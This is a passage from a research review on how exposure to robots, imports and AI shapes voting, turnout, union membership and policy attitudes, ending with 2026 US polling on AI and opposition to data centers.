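Frey and colleagues also estimated how the 2016 election would have gone with fewer robots. If exposure to robots had grown 10 percent less, Trump would have lost Michigan. If it had grown 95 percent less, he would also have lost Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton would have won the Electoral College 278 to 260. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so if the effect of robots were even slightly smaller than estimated, Trump would still have won the state and the presidency. His actual margin in the three states was about 78,000 votes combined, small enough that many other things could also have changed the result.

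### From regions to workers

Regional results can't show whether the workers at risk are the ones who change their votes. Current occupation is a poor guide to who those workers are. Someone who lost a car-factory job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would count as safe, because the cleaning job is hard to automate. Anelli and colleagues therefore used employment records from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs people of the same age, gender, education and region as each voter used to have. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

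People with one standard deviation more exposure on this measure were 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right. The effect was 1.3 percentage points when the researchers rated occupations by how much their workers feared new technology. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*, which describes the version published in 2021, gives an average radical-right vote of 4.8 percent.

The researchers also sorted parties by whether they were on the economic left or right and whether they favored free trade or protection. They estimate that one standard deviation more exposure raised the vote for the protectionist right by about 2.3 points and lowered it for the pro-trade left and the pro-trade right by about 1.4 points each. The protectionist left gained about 0.4 points, which could be chance.

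These results held when the researchers left out car workers and when they compared people only with others in the same region. The 2021 version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, reports that the results also held after adjusting for nativism, cultural traditionalism and exposure to globalization.

### Imports moved votes the same way

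David Autor and colleagues in the United States, and Colantone and Stanig in Western Europe, had already used the regional method and found that Chinese imports moved voters toward nationalist parties and candidates. Colantone told Bocconi University that people who lose out to globalization and to automation tend to vote in similar ways. *Globalization and Automation Fuel Rise of Right-Wing Populism in Europe* summarizes a study of trade and automation in 15 countries from 1990 to 2018. Trade strengthened right-wing populists, automation strengthened the extreme right, and financial crises made both effects larger.

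When Frey and colleagues adjusted for Chinese imports, the estimated effect of robots hardly changed, so the similarity is not just due to robots and imports arriving in the same towns.

This can be consistent with the survey experiments, in which people objected more to foreign competition than to machines. The experiments asked what the government should do about a layoff, whereas an election offers only a few parties. A worker who wants protection from robots and a worker who wants protection from imports may both vote for the only party that promises to protect workers from change.

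### Support for the left, and welfare that didn't help

Some studies find that people threatened by machines also turn to the left. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled 20 waves of an international survey and found that workers exposed to technological change were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left as well as for right-wing populists. Owen (2020) used the same survey series and also found that vulnerable workers supported either a left party or right-wing populists.

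This conflicts with Anelli and colleagues, who found that the pro-trade left lost votes. One possible reason is that factory workers have long voted for the left, so comparing occupations may partly capture old loyalties. Anelli and colleagues compared people by how much their prospects had worsened, which is closer to measuring a change.

Gingrich also tested whether governments could soften the reaction by helping the people affected, for example through early retirement benefits, more public services or job protection. Differences in such help had little effect on how these people voted. Where spending and job protection did matter, they increased voting both for the left and for right-wing populists. In the study of 15 countries, welfare spending also seemed ineffective.

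That counts against the idea that compensation can prevent a backlash. But countries with generous benefits differ from others in many other ways, and their voters may have come to expect more from the government.

### Fear of falling

Compensation may fail because these voters mainly fear losing their standing relative to others. Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, argues that support for right-wing populists comes from people who feel they are falling behind others rather than from people who have become poor. Someone whose pay stays at $40,000 while the median wage rises from $38,000 to $45,000 has lost no income but has dropped from the upper half of earners to the lower half, which unemployment benefits would not change.

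In repeated surveys of the same people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, workers who stayed in shrinking routine jobs became more drawn to conservative and right-wing populist parties. Kurer found that when they lost those jobs, this support faded and their concerns became more economic.

Im, Mayer and colleagues (2019) linked the risk of automation to radical-right voting in 11 Western European countries in *The "Losers Of Automation"*. They cite earlier work that found the strongest support among people just above poverty who saw a risk of falling into it. Estimates by Anelli and colleagues fit this pattern. Among people with similar exposure and values, production workers who still had a job were about 3 points more likely to vote for the radical right than the unemployed.

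According to Poliscidata, Jacobs and Kayser also found that people who had moved down the social ladder were more likely to support the far right, while moving up made little difference. *Who Is Left Behind?* measured people's position in the income ranking and likewise concluded that loss of economic status drives support for the radical right.

If Kurer is right, counting layoffs underestimates the political effect of machines, because when a plant replaces 40 of its 100 workers, the other 60 worry too. In that case, the people most likely to vote for the radical right may not be the ones who lost their jobs.

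### People who gain from technology

New technology can also affect the votes of workers who gain from it. *Automation and AI Research Project*, by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, summarizes a study by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll of the spread of digital technology in the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2017. The study found that workers with little education lost slightly, while those with moderate or high education benefited and became more likely to vote and to support the governing party.

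Regional studies can hide how strongly the losers react, because a town may contain both the engineer who runs the new machines and the assembler they replaced. If the engineer rewards the government and the assembler punishes it, the town's result may barely change. Studies of individuals show the losers' reaction better.

### Fewer votes where robots arrive

The evidence so far covers which party people choose, not whether they vote. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) compared how robots and Chinese imports affected turnout. They studied the elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016, when two-term presidents were stepping down, and included exposure to both robots and imports in the same analysis.

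| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Annual household income per adult | −$571 | −$762 |
| Growth in manufacturing employment | about −1 point | about −5 points |
| Growth in votes for president | −1.0 points | +0.6 points |
| Growth in votes for the House of Representatives | −1.3 points | +1.8 points |

*From the estimates of Chugunova and colleagues. The effect of imports on votes for president could be chance, and the effect on votes for the House is of borderline statistical significance.*

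Robots and imports cost households similar amounts, but only robots reduced voting. The number of votes for president grew by 7.9 percent on average over eight years, and one standard deviation more exposure to robots cut that growth by about an eighth. The difference between the effects of robots and imports is statistically significant for both kinds of election. The analysis adjusts for migration, population growth, swing states and spending on campaign advertising.

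Chugunova and colleagues also estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout by about 1 percentage point. There are about 1,500 adult citizens for every thousand workers, so each robot meant about 15 fewer voters (their own rounding gives 13). They conclude that robots kept about a million people from voting in each eight-year period. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right that each robot eliminated about 5.6 jobs, more than twice as many people stopped voting as lost jobs, so many of those who stopped voting must have kept their jobs or never had one that a robot could take.

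A large American survey showed a similar pattern among individuals. People with one standard deviation more exposure to robots were 12 percentage points less likely to say they had voted in the last presidential election. Overall, 71 percent of the sample said they had voted. Exposure to imports made no difference. The robot result is less convincing than the regional one, because the researchers predicted each person's exposure partly from the father's occupation and education. They adjusted for respondents' own schooling and income, but people from working-class families may vote less for reasons unrelated to robots.

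### What people think the government can do

Why would robots discourage voting when imports don't? Chugunova and colleagues start from a common model of the benefit a person gets from voting:

U = B × P + D − C

B is how much better off the voter would be if the preferred candidate won, P is the chance that one vote decides the election, D is the satisfaction of voting itself, and C is the effort of voting. B is small for a worker who worries about machines but thinks no government can do anything about them. A party's campaign against imports may also raise D for its supporters.

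To test this, the researchers surveyed 835 Americans in February and March 2021. Like participants in the garment-plant study, they read a news article about layoffs at a factory. The article attributed the layoffs to labor-saving technology, foreign competition (especially from China), or a reorganization by managers.

| Answer | Technology | Trade | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layoffs were inevitable | 50 | 30 | 37 |
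| The federal government could have prevented them | 6 | 21 | 3 |
| The government should do nothing | 9 | 5 | 11 |

*Percentage of respondents choosing each answer in the survey by Chugunova and colleagues. The first two rows come from the same question.*

Respondents thought all three causes did about equal damage to the workers and to society, but they were much more likely to say the government could have prevented the layoffs when trade was the cause. After the technology story, 28 percent advised the workers to retrain for a new occupation before looking for work, compared with 20 percent after the trade story.

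This is better evidence that people see machines as unstoppable than the layoff experiments provided. But few people concluded that the government should do nothing. After the technology story, respondents also agreed more strongly than after the trade story that politicians paid too little attention to the problem. They seem to have wanted government help while doubting that the government could have saved the jobs.

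The link from these beliefs to turnout is still a guess. Respondents to all three stories agreed strongly that voting is important (an average of 6.3 on a seven-point scale), and we can't tell from the survey whether any of them later stayed home. The survey also took place more than four years after the last election in the study. The explanation doesn't quite fit the model either, because P is almost zero in a national election, so a voter who calculated strictly would hardly care how large B was. If beliefs about government affect turnout, it is probably because politics feels irrelevant to people who think it can't solve their problem.

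Their doubts about government may be partly right. Feigenbaum and Hall found that members of the House voted for more protectionist trade bills when Chinese imports hit their districts harder. Chugunova and colleagues point out that factory owners and workers both want protection from imports, but owners often gain from automation. A politician who helps workers against machines therefore often has to oppose their employer.

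Presidential candidates also ran fewer and cheaper television advertisements where exposure to robots was high, but not where exposure to imports was high. Their advertisements in areas with high exposure to robots were more likely to link jobs to trade, and less likely to mention social security or to mention jobs without mentioning trade. Challengers also talked more about trade in their campaign speeches in places with many robots, as described earlier. It isn't clear whether less advertising led to lower turnout or the reverse, because parties may spend less in places where they expect fewer people to vote.

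### Weaker unions

Unions inform their members about politics and get them to the polls. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that unions also lead workers to think about politics in terms of class rather than culture or ethnicity. If robots weaken unions, this could explain both the lower turnout and the shift to the right. Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of unions was probably part of the reason the reaction was right-wing.

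Agnolin and colleagues estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 Western European countries from 2002 to 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots lowered the share of workers in unions by about a third of a standard deviation. The share fell because jobs moved from factories, where unions were strong, to services, where they were weaker. Membership did not clearly fall within the industries that bought the most robots.

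Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, found a similar effect in the United States between 2004 and 2014 but proposes a different reason. Machines make skilled workers more productive, so those workers have less to gain from a union that evens out pay. One more robot per thousand workers reduced union membership in a congressional district by about 700 and made the district's representative 1.3 points less likely to vote the way unions wanted (2 points in the paper's abstract). Job losses explained only part of this, and the effect disappeared once Balcázar removed the part that worked through union membership.

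Weaker unions are a plausible reason for the shift to the right, but a less convincing reason for the difference in turnout between areas hit by robots and those hit by imports, because imports destroyed union jobs too. Chugunova and colleagues estimate that imports reduced manufacturing employment about five times as much as robots did. If losing unionized factory jobs were what kept people from voting, imports should have lowered turnout more than robots did.

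### Less angry, less mobilized or angry at someone else?

There is little sign that people who lose out to machines are less angry. In Europe, Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. In the American survey, people reported similar emotions about layoffs whatever had caused them.

The American evidence fits lower mobilization better. Europeans more exposed to robots also felt less able to influence politics, which could discourage them from voting too. However, the turnout studies cited here cover only the United States.

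Lower turnout may explain part of Trump's gain, so the gain doesn't prove that robots won him new supporters. Suppose 1,000 people in a county would have voted, 500 for each party. Chugunova and colleagues estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduces the growth in votes by about 2 points, or about 20 voters here. If all 20 were Democrats who stayed home, the Republican share would rise from 50 to 51 percent without anyone changing sides. That is about three quarters of the 1.3 points that Frey and colleagues estimate. It is an upper limit, since some of those who stayed home were surely Republicans, and the comparison is rough because the two studies cover different years.

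Votes don't show whom people blame, so it is harder to tell whether those who do vote are angry at someone else. Trump barely mentioned technology, so a vote for him could not have been a vote for limits on machines. In Europe, however, Anelli and colleagues say the radical right promises broad protection, including taxes on companies that adopt robots, so some of its voters may have had machines in mind.

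The gains of the protectionist right are the best evidence of misplaced blame, but confusing robots with imports doesn't fully explain them. The protectionist left and right both promised to limit trade, so that confusion alone should have helped them about equally. The left gained less than a fifth as much as the right. Voters seem to have wanted something else that the right offered, perhaps less immigration, a return to an older way of life or a way to punish the established parties.

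## Do people react to AI as they reacted to robots and offshoring?

So far, people have reacted to AI much as they reacted to robots. They object to it less than to offshoring, and they want the government to retrain workers who lose out to it. But most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now. AI also differs from factory robots in ways that could change the reaction. It threatens office and professional workers, a few well-known companies own the leading systems, and many voters use it themselves.

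### AI compared with offshoring

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, the political scientists Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in a YouGov survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians (*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*). Respondents judged scenarios that involved either offshoring or generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. The scenarios varied in their effects on jobs and prices.

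People favored AI over offshoring. The earlier four-country experiment by Magistro and colleagues could not test this preference because every respondent read about automation. The new experiment specifies job and price effects for both AI and offshoring, so people who cared only about those effects should have judged the two alike when the numbers were the same. The preference for AI must therefore come from something else. People may dislike foreigners' gains, want work to stay at home or feel goodwill toward technology, but the experiment does not separate these motives.

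Respondents were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs, whichever change they were judging. This is surprising if voters want tariffs mainly to save jobs, since tariffs raise prices. But the result depends partly on the sizes of the price and job changes the researchers chose, because a large price cut will outweigh a small job loss. Respondents also knew exactly what caused the lower price, whereas shoppers rarely know whether imports or software made something cheaper. People notice when a local plant closes, so prices probably count for less in elections than in the experiment.

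*Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) finds that support for AI fell when it came with job losses. Democrats were generally positive even then, while Republicans became more skeptical. Canadians' views were mixed. The party gap may have changed since the survey, which took place when Joe Biden was president. Donald Trump has since embraced AI, and Republican voters may follow him, as many seem to have done on trade.

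### Retraining comes first

The same survey asked what the government should do. According to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, respondents of every party in both countries ranked retraining first. Greater regulatory oversight came second and a larger safety net third. Training was also the most popular measure in the Spanish layoff survey and in the four-country experiment.

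Retraining may appeal to people partly because it is vague. Beatrice Magistro, who led the study, asks whether it means teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI is less likely to affect. A translator who learns to use AI may still compete with other translators for fewer jobs, and one who trains as a nurse may earn less for years. People who rank retraining first have not necessarily accepted either outcome.

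The team's 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts in its subtitle that an "anger economy" will "supercharge populism." Their reasoning, set out in their 2024 essay, is that globalization made countries richer but took good jobs from many workers, and radical-right movements gained from the resentment. AI could do the same, they argue, unless governments invest in retraining and education in time.

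The comparison has two weaknesses. In the team's own experiment, people were more favorable to AI than to globalization, so the same job losses may cause less anger. And in the European studies described earlier, welfare spending did little to keep threatened workers from voting for right-wing populists. Retraining might work better than benefits, but its popularity in surveys does not show that it would prevent a backlash.

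### Beliefs about what AI does to workers

People who think AI replaces workers want different policies from people who think it helps workers. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by the same team, asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect wages, hiring, prices and other parts of the economy. The researchers then used latent class analysis to group respondents by the pattern of their answers rather than by traits such as age or party.

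*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) describes four groups. "Complementers" think AI makes workers more capable, while "Substituters" think it replaces them. A third group doubts that AI will have the promised effects, and a fourth is unsure what it will do. Substituters were somewhat more common than Complementers.

Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, strict regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred education, retraining and social insurance. Substituters also tended to be more conservative than Complementers.

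The link to immigration resembles the pattern in the 2016 election survey, where workers in jobs at risk of automation wanted fewer immigrants. Misplaced blame is a less likely explanation here, because these people had just said that AI replaces workers. They may see immigration limits as another way to protect jobs. But conservatives tend to want less immigration anyway, and the survey did not test whether changing people's beliefs would change their policy views.

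*Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a British survey, in which 10 percent of workers expected to gain personally from AI and 24 percent expected to lose. Both groups supported redistribution to about the same degree, but they differed on immigration and on investment in education and training. If fear of AI mainly created demand for compensation, those who expected to lose should have wanted more redistribution.

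Politicians seem to be more optimistic about technology than their voters. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought technology complements workers, and favored long-term policies. Constituents were more likely to think it replaces workers, and wanted protection from immediate harm. In places with a lot of earlier automation, politicians were more skeptical of technology's benefits. They may have learned from watching what machines did to local jobs. If so, the gap between politicians and voters could narrow as AI's effects become easier to see.

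### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Most experiments ask people to read about technology, but in *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some participants use it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who already had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three short tasks and told the other 537 to work without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complex text.

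ChatGPT users did not become more worried about their jobs or more negative about AI, although the researchers had expected both. Users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than the others to see AI as beneficial to people like them or in general. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. But they also became more supportive of government training programs and placed themselves further to the left. Their support for unemployment benefits and government job guarantees rose too, though these increases were only borderline significant.

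Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to gain from AI themselves but realized that others might lose. That would be a sociotropic judgment, like the judgments people make about migrants' effect on the country. Results for separate groups raise some doubt about this explanation.

| Group | Worked without ChatGPT | Worked with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 | 10 |
| Women | 13 | 7 |
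| No university degree | 6 | 14 |
| University degree | 11 | 8 |

*Percentage who thought they were likely to lose their job within five years because they were not good enough with technology or because someone better at it would replace them, from Haslberger and colleagues.*

Using ChatGPT more than doubled this fear among people without a degree, and their views on social policy also changed the most. Women became less worried, and their support for unemployment benefits fell by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Men, if anything, became more worried, and their support rose by about as much. So the groups whose fear rose wanted more help, as self-interest would predict. These groups are small, and some of the differences could be due to chance, but the average may combine people who felt safer with people who felt less safe.

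The shift to the left is also uncertain. Participants rated their political position just after answering questions about social policy, so some may have described themselves as more left-wing to match those answers. The abstract of the journal version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025), *Rage against the machine?*, emphasizes support for training and similar policies and does not mention the shift.

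At the end, participants wrote a few words about what matters most in dealing with AI's effects on work. The researchers removed 37 of the ChatGPT group's answers because ChatGPT had probably written them. The most common theme in the rest was that AI was too limited to replace people on a large scale, and ChatGPT users emphasized it slightly more than the others. Part of their calm therefore came from the software's limits in 2023. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' warning that workers may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more.

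Watching AI do one's own work seems to affect policy views differently from using it. In a 2025 experiment summarized by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for regulating AI, but not for traditional redistribution. In the British experiment, using AI lowered support for limits on it and raised support for social policy. One possible explanation is that workers see AI as a tool when they ask it to improve an email, but as a rival when they watch it do their job. However, the experiments also differed in their participants and questions.

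### Counties that hired for AI

Voting data on AI are scarce. Antoniades and colleagues, whose team includes Carlos Felipe Balcázar, the author of the earlier study of robots and unions, compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They measured a county's exposure to AI with the same kind of formula as the robot studies, but used job advertisements:

A_c = Σ_j s_cj × Δa_cj

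Here s_cj is the share of county c's workers who were in occupation j around 2009, and Δa_cj is the change in the share of that occupation's local vacancies that listed AI skills. Suppose a tenth of a county's workers are in occupations where the AI share of vacancies rises from 1 to 2 percent, and nothing changes in other occupations. The county's exposure is 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 percentage points, about one standard deviation.

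The Democratic vote share was 3.4 points higher in places with one standard deviation more exposure to AI. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. Places with more robots, by contrast, moved toward Trump.

Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that AI hiring signals a growing local economy, and voters often reward the president's party for growth. In a separate voter survey, moderates accounted for most of the extra support for Biden and also reported better economic conditions. The second is that AI jobs attract educated workers, who tend to vote for Democrats, so a county can move left as they arrive even if no one changes their mind.

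It is hard to believe that AI hiring alone caused an effect this large. In a county with 5,000 vacancies, 0.1 percent is five jobs, which must be a proxy for something larger, such as a general boom or an influx of graduates. The results held after adjusting for robots, imports, the pandemic and broad local trends. But Δa_cj measures each county's own hiring, whereas the robot studies used national or foreign adoption so that local conditions could not drive the measure. Although ChatGPT's release was a surprise, the counties that then hired AI specialists were not a random set.

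The study also can't separate support for the left from support for the party in power. A Democrat was president during the AI boom, and if voters were rewarding growth, the same boom under a Republican might have helped Republicans. Most importantly, the study measures where AI created demand for workers, not where it eliminated jobs. That makes it more like the British study of digital technology, in which educated workers who gained became more likely to support the governing party, than the studies of people who lost out to robots.

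### What a job provides besides pay

If AI eliminates many jobs, money may not make up for everything people lose. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, the AI company where Jacobs also works. Jacobs sorted workers by what they mainly value in their jobs and asked what they would do if they could no longer do their job but received a guaranteed income.

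| What workers mainly value | Share of workers | Most common plan on a guaranteed income |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | about 33 | Volunteering or caregiving (57) |
| Pay and benefits | 26 | Leisure or travel (79) |
| Company and a sense of belonging | 23 | Volunteering or caregiving (51) |
| Recognition and prestige | 17 | Starting a business or finding another job (55) |

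*Figures are percentages from Jacobs. Those in parentheses are shares of each group.*

These motives were about equally common among high and low earners and among office and manual workers. Most people would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would keep the job even if offered 120 percent of it. If the forty replaced workers in the invented town were typical, about eight would have turned down $48,000 a year to leave their $40,000 jobs. Paying them the $12,000 a year they lost would not restore what they valued. This helps explain why voters may prefer blocking to compensation, though the survey did not include a choice between the two.

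Workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept less money to leave it, by 2 to 4 percent of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. They may see less value in a job they expect to lose anyway, or pessimists may both fear AI and ask for less. Jacobs notes that the survey can't show which.

People who worked mainly for pay were the most negative about AI's effect on politics, the most supportive of redistribution, and the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions. But among people who valued other things about their work, political pessimism and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose faster as they expected more harm from AI. This fits Kurer's argument that threatened workers fear losing their standing as well as their income, and suggests that a political reaction to AI need not be confined to factory workers. These are correlations,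 however, and people who distrust the system may also expect the worst from AI.

### A grievance that politicians have hardly used

By late 2024 many people wanted politicians to act on AI, but a political message about it did not necessarily mobilize them. Battiston and colleagues let respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on AI and automation, or none. Among people who had read no political statement first, 45 percent said they would sign a petition. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample then signed on the petition website, and about half of the signers chose the balanced petition.

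Reading an optimistic or balanced statement lowered people's willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points. The statements also brought people's views closer together, because optimists reacted more to the pessimistic statement and pessimists to the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues think this explains why politicians avoid the subject, since a party that wants conflict gains little from an issue that calms people and reduces their disagreements.

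Part of the reason may be that people did not know much about AI. Only 24 percent correctly said that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, less than the one-third expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Opinions based on so little knowledge could change quickly. The statements also came from a fictitious politician and did not blame a particular company, so the results don't show how people would respond to a well-known candidate who did.

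In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, and used a language model to find and classify those about AI and work. Even in 2026, these made up less than 1 percent of speeches. Of the responses politicians proposed in them, 55 percent were about investing in AI or helping firms adopt it, 22 percent about regulating or restricting it, 21 percent about training, and 2 percent about compensation.

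The radical left called most clearly for restricting AI. Radical-right parties mostly joined the mainstream right in presenting AI as an opportunity, although workers at risk of automation are more likely to vote for them. In the 2023 North American survey, people who thought AI replaces workers also leaned conservative. Trump has since embraced AI, so conservative voters who still fear it have few leaders on their side who share that fear.

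Some politicians have presented machines as an alternative to migrants. The Parti Québécois, a nationalist party in Quebec, proposed filling labor shortages with automation and robots instead of immigrants. Magistro and colleagues warn that American Republicans could adopt the same idea, which would appeal to voters who worry about cultural change. But voters who think AI replaces workers might be hard to persuade, because they tend to want limits on machines as well as fewer migrants.

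### What is new about AI

AI affects workers who were mostly unaffected by earlier machines, and some writers expect this to transform politics. *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'* (Chakravorti) suggests that knowledge workers in swing states could drive a political revolt. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) argues that AI undermines graduates' belief that a degree leads to a good job. Graduates who feel cheated by the system may then lose faith in politics. Antoniades and colleagues cite other work by Inglese suggesting that young people may move to the left in response to AI.

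It is still mostly conjecture that office workers react differently from factory workers, politically, when machines threaten them. In the British survey by Green and colleagues, who expected to win or lose depended on education, gender, age and sector as well as occupation. The American voting study covers places where demand for AI skills was growing. The video experiment comes closest to testing this, because it showed workers AI doing tasks from their own occupation, but it measured policy opinions, not votes.

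Concentrated ownership of AI could matter because it gives people someone to blame. AI is associated with a handful of famous companies and chief executives, whereas earlier machines had many makers. A 2026 opinion column in Newsday argues that these executives have made themselves targets of anger by warning of terrible consequences and going ahead anyway. It mentions Alex Karp of Palantir, who has predicted "deep societal upheavals," and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has said that some kinds of jobs could disappear entirely.

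The evidence for this idea is only indirect. In Jeffrey's study, described earlier, rhetoric against the rich raised support for redistribution. In the three-country survey by Battiston and colleagues, support for constraints on big technology companies rose slightly after any political statement about AI, even an optimistic one. That looks more like a response to the subject of AI than anger at the companies. None of these studies tested whether naming an AI company makes people more willing to restrict AI.

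The best-supported finding is that personal use affects attitudes to AI, at least in the short term. People can use ChatGPT at home, unlike a factory robot, and in a 2023 experiment half an hour with it made British adults more positive about AI. Only 30 percent of them used ChatGPT at least once a week. However, the experiment measured attitudes immediately afterwards, and the software was much weaker than today's. Someone who uses current AI at work may find it more helpful than the participants did, but may also find it easier to imagine being replaced.

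Repeating the experiment with current systems would show which reaction is stronger. Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes a follow-up with 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. Some participants will watch experts predict AI's economic effects, and others will watch a simulated encounter in which AI acts as a coworker or a competitor. Comparing reactions to the coworker and the competitor would help show whether people judge AI by its usefulness to them or by the threat to their jobs.

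## Is there a political backlash against AI, and what does it demand?

By the end of 2026, the United States had a political backlash against AI, mainly against data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Most Americans also expected AI to eliminate jobs, but few chose a candidate for that reason. Most wanted the government to regulate AI more strictly and to help workers who lose out to it. Ideas for stopping employers from replacing people with AI were much vaguer.

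### High dislike, growing opposition to data centers

Throughout 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Polls put the share at 60 percent of registered voters in January (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*), 63 percent of adults in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), 71 percent in early May (YouGov, 2026) and 64 percent in an AP-NORC poll published in October. The polls differ in wording and sample, so gaps of a few points mean little, and there is no clear upward trend. Party made little difference. At the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly.

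Opinion was more lopsided on jobs. In a survey of 1,001 registered voters on April 17–20, 56 percent said AI mostly hurts job creation in the United States, 21 percent said it helps and 21 percent said it makes no difference (Balara 2026, *Fox News Poll*). In March, 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic (Quinnipiac University Poll 2026, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

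People worried less about themselves. In the Fox poll, 30 percent said AI hurt their personal lives and 26 percent said it helped. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. Only 27 percent were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, and 47 percent were not worried at all. As with migrants, people seem to judge AI more by how it may affect the country than by how it may affect them.

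The best evidence of change during the year comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, four months apart. Because 1,241 people took part in both, a change in respondents can't explain the shifts.

| Answer | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centers in their area | 49 | 61 |
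| Democrats who oppose them | 57 | 69 |
| Republicans who oppose them | 39 | 54 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65 | 68 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over the next ten years | 42 | 39 |

*Percentage of respondents giving each answer in the 2026 surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance.*

Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points, while opinion of AI itself hardly changed. The share strongly opposed to data centers rose from 31 to 44 percent. Republicans' views changed more than Democrats', so the gap between the parties narrowed slightly.

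The summer survey also found that 58 percent of people expected AI to have a negative impact on "employment and jobs" over the next ten years, while 12 percent expected a positive one. People who used AI often were far less negative about its overall effect on the country than people who never used it (29 percent against 54). But they were about as negative about jobs (57 against 58) and nearly as opposed to local data centers (60 against 64). In the British experiment, half an hour with ChatGPT made people more positive about AI, but regular users may like the tool and still think it will put people out of work. The survey can't show whether using AI changed anyone's mind.

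### Few voters put AI first

Voters can dislike AI without basing their vote on it. AI was still a minor issue in 2026, though more salient than automation had been in 2016, when hardly any voters named automation as a top problem. Early in 2026, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other over the previous year, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. In an NBC News poll in October, 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports this result and argues that it is a lot for a subject that nobody would have named in 2024.

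Other issues mattered far more to voters. In July, likely voters named threats to democracy (28 percent), the economy (27), immigration (16) and health care (13) as their top issues, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as their top issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

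Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff that spring about which issues would be among voters' top three in the midterms. Eighteen percent picked immigration, 15 percent tariffs and trade, and 6 percent AI and data centers. This suggests that staff still expected immigration and trade to matter more to voters than AI. The comparison is crude because the answers are guesses about voters and cover the issues in general rather than as threats to jobs. The most direct comparison would come from asking the same people how much AI, immigration and trade each threaten jobs.

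Polls about the 2026 elections seemed to contradict each other on AI. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters.

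Both results can be true because the first kind of question makes people choose one issue, while the second lets them agree that several mattered. Someone who votes on the cost of living and blames a data center for a higher electricity bill would count in both. The first question is probably the better predictor of how a person votes. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed having a data center in their community, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

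### Did the midterms show that AI can mobilize voters?

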